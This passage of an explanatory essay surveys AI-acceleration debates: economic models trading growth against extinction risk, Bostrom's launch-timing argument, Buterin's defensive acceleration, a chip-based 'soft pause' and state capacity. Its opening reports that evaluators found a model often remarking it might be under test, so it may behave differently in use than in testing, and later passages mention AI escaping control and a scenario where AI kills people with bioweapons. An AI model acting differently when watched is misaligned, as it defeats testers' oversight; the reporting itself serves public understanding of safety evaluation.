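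That month Crawford passed on news that was awkward for his own proposals, which rely heavily on testing. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, had declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because its output so often mentioned that it might be undergoing a test. Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Chris Painter of METR, the group Crawford had compared to Underwriters Laboratories, warned that the ability to measure AI was quickly falling behind AI itself. Testers can no longer take for granted that an AI model will behave the same way in use as in a test, as an electrical plug does.

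## Two economic models of growth and extinction risk

Crawford and Cowen distrust any figure for the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Economists have no reliable figure either, but they can work out what a given figure would imply. In Charles Jones's model, people accept a risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth. In a model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, faster growth can itself make extinction less likely. The models differ mainly in where the danger comes from.

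### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate $g$ but has a probability $\delta$ of killing everyone in each year of use. Society chooses how many years, $T$, to run it, then stops and keeps the resulting standard of living. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

He first uses logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Being dead counts as zero. A year of life today is worth $v$ years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 each, and economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, so $v$ is about 6. After $T$ years of growth the utility of a year of life has risen to $v + gT$, and the chance of having survived is $e^{-\delta T}$. Society therefore chooses $T$ to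 maximise

$$e^{-\delta T}(v + gT)$$

Running the AI for a little longer adds utility at the rate $g$, but risks everything people already have, $v + gT$, at the rate $\delta$. The best time to stop is when $g = \delta(v + gT)$, or

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta} - \frac{v}{g}$$

If growth is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, $T$ is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises about 55-fold and the chance of survival is about 67 per cent, so this society should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", but the choice between them determines whether society should use the AI at all.

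The last of the forty years also add very little to expected utility, which is 6 without the AI and 6.70 with the full run. Stopping after twenty years gives 6.55, nearly four-fifths of the gain, with an extinction risk of 18 per cent instead of 33. Someone only slightly more cautious than the formula assumes would stop much earlier.

### A ceiling on wellbeing, and longer lives

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough wealth can make up for almost any risk. Many economists assume instead that wellbeing approaches a ceiling as people get richer. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and is 1 for logarithmic utility. If $\gamma$ is 2 and a year of life is again worth 6 today, the utility of consuming $c$ times as much as now is $7 - 1/c$, which never exceeds 7. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, society should then run the AI for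 only 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57 per cent and carries a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

In a second version, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Utility | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | AI brings infinite consumption at once |
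|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic ($\gamma$ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| $\gamma$ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| $\gamma$ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When wellbeing has a ceiling, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10 per cent growth does. Longer lives justify much more. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not lose their value as people get richer. The best argument for taking the gamble is therefore medicine rather than wealth. This supports Andreessen's emphasis on the lives AI could save, if AI extends life this much.

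Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings wealth but no health benefits, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero, because more people stand to lose their lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent in one of Jones's examples, because future people would live longer too. Few longtermists would accept that result. It follows partly from his assumption that a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones points out that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and that this could justify more caution.

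Jones also leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, which summarizes and extends Jones's paper for effective altruists, added the option of a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results. With the error corrected, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Risk per year and risk per step

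In Jones's model, a society that leaves the AI switched off faces no risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts instead from the fact that nuclear weapons and the means to engineer dangerous viruses already exist. It distinguishes state risk, which people face for every year they spend at a level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to the next level. Nick Bostrom called transition risk "step risk", and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits the newer name to the philosopher Toby Ord.

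Suppose a society needs a hundred years to get through a dangerous stage of technology, and each year carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe. Its chance of survival is about 82 per cent. If it develops twice as fast, it spends only fifty years in danger, and its chance of survival rises to about 90 per cent. Suppose instead that the only risk comes from ten inventions the society must make, each with a 2 per cent chance of destroying it. Its chance of survival is again about 82 per cent, whether the inventions take a hundred years or fifty.

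In general, if $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot{A}$ the speed at which it rises and $\delta(A)$ the yearly risk at each level, total state risk is

$$X = \int \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

and the chance of survival is $e^{-X}$. Speed appears in the denominator, so doubling it at every level halves $X$.

The two kinds of risk have opposite implications for halting technological progress altogether. If a society halts in the middle of the dangerous century, it faces a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe every year for ever, so a catastrophe will eventually happen. But if the danger comes entirely from new inventions, a society is safest if it stops making them.

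Speed lowers state risk only if the later levels are safer. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, $X$ is infinite and catastrophe is certain at almost any speed. Anyone who relies on this argument has to explain why technology that has so far made the world more dangerous would eventually make it safe.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that safety is a luxury. Jones's utility function with $\gamma$ = 2 shows why. If people at today's level of consumption give up a tenth of it to reduce the risk, they each lose 0.11 units of utility a year. People ten times richer who give up a tenth lose only 0.011 units, and they value the lives protected slightly more, so they should be willing to pay for a lot more safety.

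In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if nobody responds, but a society can always lower the risk by keeping its old standard of living and spending all its new wealth on safety. At first people are poor, so the planner accepts every new technology and the yearly risk rises. Later the planner spends more on safety and the risk falls. This rise and fall is called a Kuznets curve, after an economist who proposed the same shape for inequality. Humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if $\gamma$ is above 1, the same assumption that makes Jones's society reluctant to gamble on AI.

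In their worked example, the danger begins in 1949, and the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall around the middle of this century. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year advance in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. So even where acceleration helps, the benefit is small compared with the risks that people in AI safety discuss.

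The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, explains that the early model tied risk to how much people consume, whereas new technology probably causes the worst risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made risk depend on technology, which they believe answers his objection.

### What decides the result for AI

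The argument for acceleration is strongest for state risk, but AI creates both kinds. If terrorists can use an existing model to design a virus, the danger lasts as long as the model is available and defences are weak. If a new system turns out to be beyond human control, the danger comes from building it and switching it on, and building it sooner does not avoid that danger.

Speed can even increase transition risk. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power $\zeta$. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by $2^\zeta$ and halves the number of years. Total risk therefore stays the same if $\zeta$ is 1, as in Jones's models, and doubles if $\zeta$ is 2. A value above 1 is plausible for AI, because a company that releases models twice as fast has less time to learn from one before it trains the next.

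Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a good planner can offset some of this by spending more on safety when progress is fast. This works best when one precaution covers many dangers, such as monitoring a city's wastewater for new viruses. It works less well when every laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and they acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the benefit.

Safety work also has to keep pace with AI. Suppose researchers can reduce the risk of switching on a superintelligent system from 20 per cent to 2 per cent over the next ten years, at a steady rate that does not depend on how fast AI advances. The risk is 2 per cent if the system arrives in ten years, but 11 per cent if companies move twice as fast and it arrives in five. The earlier arrival would avoid five years of other dangers, but at 0.1 per cent a year those add up to only half a percentage point. Trammell and Aschenbrenner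 give a more abstract example in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule and faster technology turns a survivable future into certain catastrophe.

They also assume that all technologies speed up together. Their main result therefore does not cover a programme that accelerates AI but not vaccines or computer security. Their model does not include rival countries either. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, Carl Shulman objected that governments build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and will do so however rich they are. This is a serious objection for AI, since Andreessen and Cowen both argue for speed partly because of competition with China. If that competition is as fierce as they think, richer countries may not invest in safety as the model predicts.

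### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's recent work takes up the question Jones left out, which is how long to wait while AI becomes safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He counts only the interests of people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. An immediate launch with a probability $x$ of killing everyone would therefore lengthen the average life if

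$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Very few people would accept a 97 per cent chance of dying soon, and a launch can usually be delayed rather than abandoned. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall as researchers work on safety. People should wait as long as another year's delay improves the chance of a successful launch by more than the share of people who die in that year. If people have 40 years left to live on average, that share is about 2.5 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is a little over nine years. If it halves every year, the best wait is four years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, people should launch at once. Bostrom likewise finds that the best waits are longest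 when safety improves at a moderate or fairly slow rate.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan requires a company or government to stop just when it has the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom adds tests to help decide when to launch, but notes that they are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

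His decision to count only living people matters more than any of these details. Ageing does not threaten the species, so someone who cares only about humanity's survival should compare the gain from waiting with the risk of extinction from some other cause in the meantime. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the nine-year wait in the example becomes about 38 years. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he said he had left this perspective for later work and advised readers not to fixate on the numbers.

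Some readers still thought the paper would encourage haste. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor as a general argument for acceleration. A defender replied that concern for living people may be one part of a fuller moral view, and is worth studying separately. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

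Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of the delay. Gan bases the figures on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the risk at 75 per cent if a leading laboratory, working at full speed, takes 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts. In this scenario, the final model's risk is about 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes about three months if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to the task.

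That is feasible within a one-year delay because computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that it quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat its original research path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the others for safety. But no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive it is.

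### Who cites the models

Progress studies is the techno-optimist movement most interested in this work. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, publicised Aschenbrenner's draft in *Existential risk and growth* (2019), the joint paper in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), and Bostrom's paper in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The magazine *Works in Progress* published a popular version of Aschenbrenner's argument, according to his *The Risks of Stagnation*. Crawford's arguments rely much more on history.

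James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, discussed a more pessimistic model from *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). He took it as a reminder that some people who talk about pauses and guardrails want to end AI development altogether. The paper's April 2026 revision draws a milder conclusion, that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies much more spending on AI safety.

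Other readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the models support. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), concluded from the newest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper that people cannot eliminate risk by waiting and must outrun it. It treated the cases in which slower progress is safer as extremely narrow, although it reprinted a passage describing one, where the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. In the abstract of that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say only that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high", so it could still be lower than the present rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Aschenbrenner's early model and an older one by Jones, which is that safety may deserve more attention than faster growth, other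 things being equal.

Neither the e/acc Notes nor Andreessen's manifesto uses a model of this kind. Andreessen could borrow the argument that stagnation is dangerous, but he would also have to accept that growth in the model makes people safer partly by making them willing to regulate severely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if Andreessen means society should never give up much consumption for safety, their paper does not support him.

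## Buterin's defensive acceleration

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their model that all technologies speed up together, but Vitalik Buterin wants people to choose which ones to speed up. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he favours inventions that help people defend themselves without having to obey a protector. He fears AI escaping human control, but also the central authority that someone might set up to prevent it.

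### Why AI is the exception

Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm. He shows a chart of life expectancy over the last century, where both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips. The gains from better food, sanitation and medicine outweighed all of these losses.

Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about where good technology comes from. He argues that solar panels became cheap because people worried about climate change for decades and paid for the research, and that no "techno-capital machine" would have done it for them. He describes past pollution similarly, saying that one version of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next fixes it if people make the effort. Smog and acid rain fit this pattern. But people had years to notice that damage and respond, and they might not have years with a dangerous enough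 AI.

Buterin thinks AI differs in kind from earlier inventions because it is a new type of mind that may overtake ours. He sees the rise of humans over other apes as the closest comparison. He cites a 2022 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Only about one in six of the researchers contacted responded, so the figure is rough. He also worries about a future in which AI treats people kindly but makes all the important decisions, leaving them as something like pets.

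He also fears that whoever controls AI will control everyone else. A Chinese proverb says that the sky is high and the emperor is far away, meaning that distance protects people from their rulers. Buterin reverses it in one of his headings, "The sky is near, the emperor is everywhere", because cheap surveillance removes that protection. The cryptocurrency outlet Unchained highlights his objection that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, so the free market that e/acc wants could end with a single owner of AI.

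In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, Buterin explained how a small lead could grow into dominance. Suppose one company's AI is 10 per cent more capable than its rival's. If both double every year, the lead stays at 10 per cent. But if AI helps to improve itself, so that doubling its capability $x$ also doubles its rate of growth, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2, \qquad x(t) = \frac{1}{1/x_0 - t}$$

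where $x_0$ is the starting level and $t$ is time in arbitrary units. Let the leader start at 1.1 and the rival at 1. When $t$ is 0.5, they have reached 2.44 and 2, a lead of 22 per cent. When $t$ is 0.9, they have reached 110 and 10. Shortages of chips and electricity would slow real companies long before this, and rivals can copy ideas, but the example explains why Buterin doesn't trust competition to keep power spread out.

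Buterin asked people on three social platforms whether they would rather have one body monopolise a hypothetical technology too dangerous to let everyone use, or delay it for ten years. Large majorities chose delay, whichever monopolist he named. Most respondents were his followers, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

The essay pleased people on both sides of the AI dispute. The physicist Michael Nielsen called it thoughtful, and in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) he credited it with combining ideas that people usually think conflict.

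### Defence, and who controls it

Buterin judges a technology by whether it helps defenders more than attackers and whether it spreads power or concentrates it. He thinks the two are connected. In his example, the Swiss could govern themselves democratically partly because mountains made them hard to conquer, while people on the Mongolian steppe, where horsemen could attack from any direction, had to conquer or be conquered. He wants inventions that make the world more like Switzerland. Mountains have also sheltered warlords and feuding clans, but self-government is plausibly easier when conquest is hard.

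In *d/acc*, a follow-up essay published fourteen months later, Buterin (2025) explained what goes wrong if people drop any part of the programme. If they spread technology without caring about defence, everyone has weapons, and sooner or later there is a catastrophe or someone takes permanent power by offering protection. If they want defence but don't care who controls it, they may end up with something like the "freedom tag" from a well-known thought experiment, a device everyone must wear that uploads sound and video for computers to check. If they give up on acceleration, whoever cheats will get ahead.

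For the second case, he argues that the centre is often the source of the danger. His examples come from COVID-19. It is well established that the World Health Organization was very slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air. He also suggests that government-funded research may have started the pandemic, which nobody has proved.

The forum post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises a problem with the idea of spreading power. A large group can build anything a small group can, and more. A village can run on solar panels but can't make them, because that takes mines, factories and long supply chains. A technology can therefore spread power among its users while concentrating it among its makers. Advanced AI chips are an extreme case. Buterin's test gives different results for different stages of production, and he doesn't say which stage should count.

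### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technology into biological, physical, informational and cyber categories. As an example of biological defence, he imagines a new virus in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and pocket air testers detect it early, buildings already filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out.

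The arithmetic is believable. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and filtering halves that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of infected people then take precautions that prevent 60 per cent of the infections they would have caused, the number falls to 1.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.96. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below one. There is also some evidence that cleaner air reduces infection. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared over 10,000 classrooms in the Italian region of Marche during the pandemic and found at least 80 per cent less infection where fans supplied the most fresh air. However, only 316 classrooms had ventilation fans, and those schools may have differed in other ways.

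Physical defence mostly means resilience, such as solar power and batteries that keep working when the grid fails. Buterin's favourite example of information defence is Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful, so no central authority decides what is true. He also likes prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as public forecasts.

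Cyber defence includes cryptography and formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. A proof covers every case, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tried. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code and took 2.2 person-years to build. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools that later projects could reuse.

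An American military research programme put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one part of its computer system. They could not get from there to the flight controls. But this kind of proof took far too much work to be practical for most software. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a proof for the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines, would take about 38,000 person-years, and even that assumes a long program is no harder to verify per line than a short one.

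Buterin expects AI to remove most of that cost. In September 2026 he called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", as long as developers change how they write software. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he reasons that an AI able to prove famous theorems can also prove that a complicated program is secure. He admits that people must first define "secure", and that a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something. The seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the processor works as its manual describes and left out information that leaks through timing. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks that uses such leaks.

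### Liability and a "soft pause"

The criticism that Buterin found most convincing came from people in AI safety. They said his plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but it might arrive in three, and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that air filters and verified software would then come too late unless someone also slowed the dangerous work. The 2023 essay had offered no specific way to do this, so he used the follow-up to say what regulation he would support.

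Buterin was wary of most regulation. He thought rules tend to be tied too closely to current technology, a problem he came to see in California's SB 1047. He also thought governments usually exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. He prefers liability law, which makes people pay for the damage they cause and doesn't depend on how AI works at the time.

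Buterin would hold users liable first, because they decide what an AI does. This would push companies towards tools that follow instructions closely, since customers would not want to be liable for a system that acts on its own. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it. He suggests that legal duties should grow with control, so a company that keeps control of its model would have more duties than one that gives it away. That protects open-source developers, but it also rewards a company for giving up its ability to fix or withdraw a dangerous model.

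His most original proposal is to hold the owners of hijacked equipment liable too. If an AI broke into a company's computers and used them to do great harm, the company would owe damages. This would give owners a reason to secure their machines, regardless of who built the AI.

As with factory accidents, liability works only for damage that a company can afford to pay for, and Buterin concedes that it doesn't apply to armies. He therefore describes a stronger measure, which he would support only if he became convinced that liability was not enough. Governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, and would use it if nearly superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophe.

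In one version, large AI chips would contain a component that stops them from running unless several major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, regularly renew their approval. The bodies could approve only all of these chips worldwide or none of them. The scheme would exempt consumer devices and place little burden on developers until an emergency.

If the world's supply of AI computing triples every year, a 90 per cent cut returns it to its level about two years earlier, and a 99 per cent cut to its level about four years earlier. Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work, which seems far too optimistic. COVID-19 vaccines arrived in less than a year, while new vaccines usually take about ten, but that is only a tenfold gain and it relied on years of earlier research. He also calls the pause a stopgap, because a laptop will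 probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If the supercomputer is 100,000 times as powerful as the laptop, closing that gap in five years would require a tenfold improvement every year.

### Who controls the pause

Buterin opposes central control, yet he wants a worldwide off switch. He argues that nobody could use it selectively. A government could not stop its rivals' chips while keeping its own running, and exempting an army would be harder than under an ordinary law because the limit is in the hardware. He contrasts this with Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win the AI race and then force China to accept limits, which he thinks could combine the dangers of a race with those of domination.

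This is a good answer to the fear of favouritism, but it leaves other problems. If every body must approve, any one of them can shut down the world's AI and demand something for switching it back on. A shutdown could also happen by accident. If three bodies must approve every week and each has a one in 1,000 chance of missing any given deadline, the chance of an unplanned shutdown is about 14 per cent a year. Requiring only two of the three to approve would almost remove this risk, but two captured bodies could then keep the chips running through an emergency.

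Someone must also make every manufacturer install the component. That is feasible only because few companies can make advanced chips, so the plan depends on the concentration that d/acc is supposed to reduce. Chips made before the rule would keep working. If one country's armed forces evaded a 90 per cent cut and owned the remaining tenth, the pause would give them an enormous lead.

Scott Alexander rejects the fear, which Crawford shares, that tracking chips would require oppressive surveillance. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he defends a similar scheme from 2026. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspections, and eventually either the United States or China could halt the chips. Alexander compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which still costs only $14 for a month's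 supply. The comparison makes the inspections look manageable, but it is less helpful for judging the power to halt chips, because no foreign government can shut down American pharmacies.

### When attackers use the same tools

The test is much harder to apply to AI than to an air filter, which is of no use to an attacker. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the criminal who wants to exploit them. Methods for designing vaccines can also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Buterin recommends concentrating on tools that work better for protection than for destruction. This is sensible advice for a funder choosing between projects, but it doesn't settle whether a company should release a general-purpose model.

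The two halves of the test conflict most sharply over open weights, because releasing a model spreads power but may also strengthen attackers. The conflict is becoming urgent because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer who shares much of Buterin's outlook, thinks broad access to AI is safer overall. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that people need capable AI to secure their own systems. He would reconsider if he came to believe a single model could pose a material risk of extinction. People in AI safety mostly stop short of his conclusion because they already believe a model could pose such a risk, or think it likely enough to matter.

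*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* also warns that some attacks may have no defence. Buterin discussed this in July 2025 in a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In one of its endings, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objected that attack advances very quickly in the scenario while defence hardly improves. He argued that a world with such powerful AI would also have far better air filtering, virus detection and medicine. He may be right that these defences would be possible, but they would have to be in place before the attack, and in the scenario people have already handed most decisions to the AI that plans it.

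### Who pays for defence

Most defensive technology protects people other than the buyer, so people buy too little of it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI will use a hospital's computers in an attack that costs other people $5 million, and the hospital could remove that risk by spending $20,000 on security. The spending would prevent $50,000 of expected damage, but the hospital itself would gain almost nothing. Liability for hijacked equipment would change the hospital's decision, but it would also punish a victim and might force a small clinic to close. Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere, because the fear of lawsuits keeps small firms from trying new things.

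Liability also doesn't pay for inventions that nobody can sell at a profit, such as a vaccine recipe that anyone may copy. For these Buterin wants new kinds of public funding in which no official chooses the winners. One is quadratic funding, which he helped to devise. If person $i$ gives $c_i$ to a project, its total funding should be

$$F = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2$$

Under quadratic funding, a project with a hundred donors who give $1 each should receive $10,000, while a project with one donor who gives $100 should receive $100. Sponsors provide the difference between the donations and these totals, usually scaled down to fit a fixed budget. The formula rewards broad support, but a cheat who splits $100 among a hundred false accounts also qualifies for $10,000. Buterin acknowledges that it can become a popularity contest that funds the apps people see every day but not the obscure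 software those apps depend on.

His later idea, deep funding, allocates money using small comparisons between projects instead of popularity. He cites an experiment in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000, and concludes that people are bad at judging absolute value. Jurors therefore say only which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Anyone may submit AI models to fill in the remaining comparisons, and the system gives the most weight to those that best match the jurors' answers. This is cheaper than asking experts about everything, but someone still has to supply the money, and the method gives them no reason to.

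### Projects and statements since 2024

The d/acc label has so far brought people together more than it has created institutions. A day of talks at Devcon, Ethereum's conference, in November 2024 covered biological defence, security, neurotechnology, public debate and physical resilience, according to the organisers' entry for the closing panel by Buterin and colleagues. Buterin was pleased that specialists took an interest in each other's fields. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found startups, has run a programme under the similar name def/acc.

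Buterin also funds d/acc work himself. His fund Balvi makes grants for protection against pandemics, and several of its grantees run businesses based on open-source designs. In January 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, for open and verifiable software and hardware. Nobody appears to have published a total for d/acc funding. The successes he listed in 2025 include Community Notes and prediction markets, but other people built those for their own reasons and would probably have done so without him.

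In February 2026 Buterin wrote that developing advanced AI should mean "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration". Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes his plans for running models privately on people's own machines and checking the models' behaviour with cryptography. He also wanted AI agents to use Ethereum to pay one another, post deposits and settle disputes without an intermediary. This proposal is hard to reconcile with his advice a year earlier to build AI as a tool rather than as a highly autonomous agent. An AI that can hire other AIs depends less on people, and Ethereum was designed so that no one can easily stop a payment.

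Cryptography, the defensive technology Buterin knows best, also became less certain that year. Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* that in October he warned that AI could weaken the systems that protect digital money and private messages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that by December, American security agencies and eight large companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

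Most encryption favours the defender only as long as certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and nobody has proved that they are. Verified software doesn't help if someone can break the encryption it uses. Defenders can switch to new encryption, but an attacker who has stored messages encrypted the old way can read them. Buterin's optimism about cybersecurity may still be justified, since he was talking mainly about flaws in programs, but a technology can be "defence-favouring" at one time and not later.

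He also joined an argument about whether safety-minded people should work at leading AI companies. Zvi explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but expects to have to rely on Plan C, in which careful companies keep developing AI. Alexander therefore opposes SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which asks people to quit even if others continue.

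EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin attacked a version of Plan C in which a trusted laboratory gets ahead, pushes for a worldwide halt and shares the gains later. If several laboratories try this, he argued, each will treat the others as a threat and become more secretive. He presented SURA as one option for workers who think their job is too dangerous. He also expressed sympathy for laboratories that release their weights, and suggested storing the parts of a powerful model in different countries so that no organisation holds all of it. Like the soft pause, splitting a model this way would need governments that distrust each other to agree in advance and keep cooperating in a crisis.

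## Rebuilding government institutions

Buterin's programme depends on governments that can pay for defences the market won't provide and act quickly in an emergency. Many techno-optimists doubt that American agencies can do either. Some conclude that government should not interfere. Others want to build up state capacity, the government's ability to carry out its decisions, because they think advanced technology requires it.

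A large government can have little state capacity. In 2008 California's voters approved borrowing for a high-speed railway, which officials expected to cost about $33 billion and open by 2020. The estimated cost has since passed $100 billion, and the line has not yet opened to passengers.

### A libertarian version and a liberal one

In a blog post on 1 January 2020, Tyler Cowen proposed "state capacity libertarianism" in eleven short propositions. New Savanna (2020) reproduces the opening, in which he called the libertarian movement "pretty much hollowed out" and unable to deal well with problems such as climate change. The first few propositions, quoted in Isegoria's *A strong state is distinct from a very large or tyrannical state* (2020), are that markets are very powerful, that capitalism needed a strong state in the past and still does, and that a state's strength is different from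 its size.

In *(Adjective) Libertarianism*, the economist John Cochrane (2020) most likes Cowen's point that excess regulation explains only some American failures, and he quotes Cowen's examples of the others, including traffic, schools and wasteful spending. Kling's *Should libertarians heart state capacity?* quotes a passage in which Cowen also expects people who share his view to favour infrastructure, science subsidies, nuclear power and space programmes. In *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, Hammond (2020) writes that he had noticed the same shift in his own views, and he connects it with the growing influence of the Bay Area.

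Other libertarians criticized Cowen's proposal. A reply from the Hoover Institution complained that he made eleven assertions and hardly argued for any of them. Law & Liberty's *The Inadequacy of State Capacity Libertarianism* accepted that government must be adequate to its tasks but denied that the ideal of a small state was the problem. The critics could also have pointed out that a more capable government can carry out bad policies more effectively too. Cowen wants a strong state to maintain and extend capitalism, but the next administration may not share that goal.

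Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson made a similar case to liberals in their book *Abundance* (2025). They argue that Democrats subsidise things people need, such as housing and clean energy, while defending rules that prevent anyone from building them. One of their examples is Tahanan, a block of 145 small flats for homeless people in San Francisco. Private donors paid for it, which freed the builders from many of the city's usual requirements. They finished in three years at under $400,000 a flat. Another example is the reopening of a motorway in Philadelphia after a bridge collapsed in June 2023. Pennsylvania's governor suspended the normal procedures, and traffic was moving again in twelve days.

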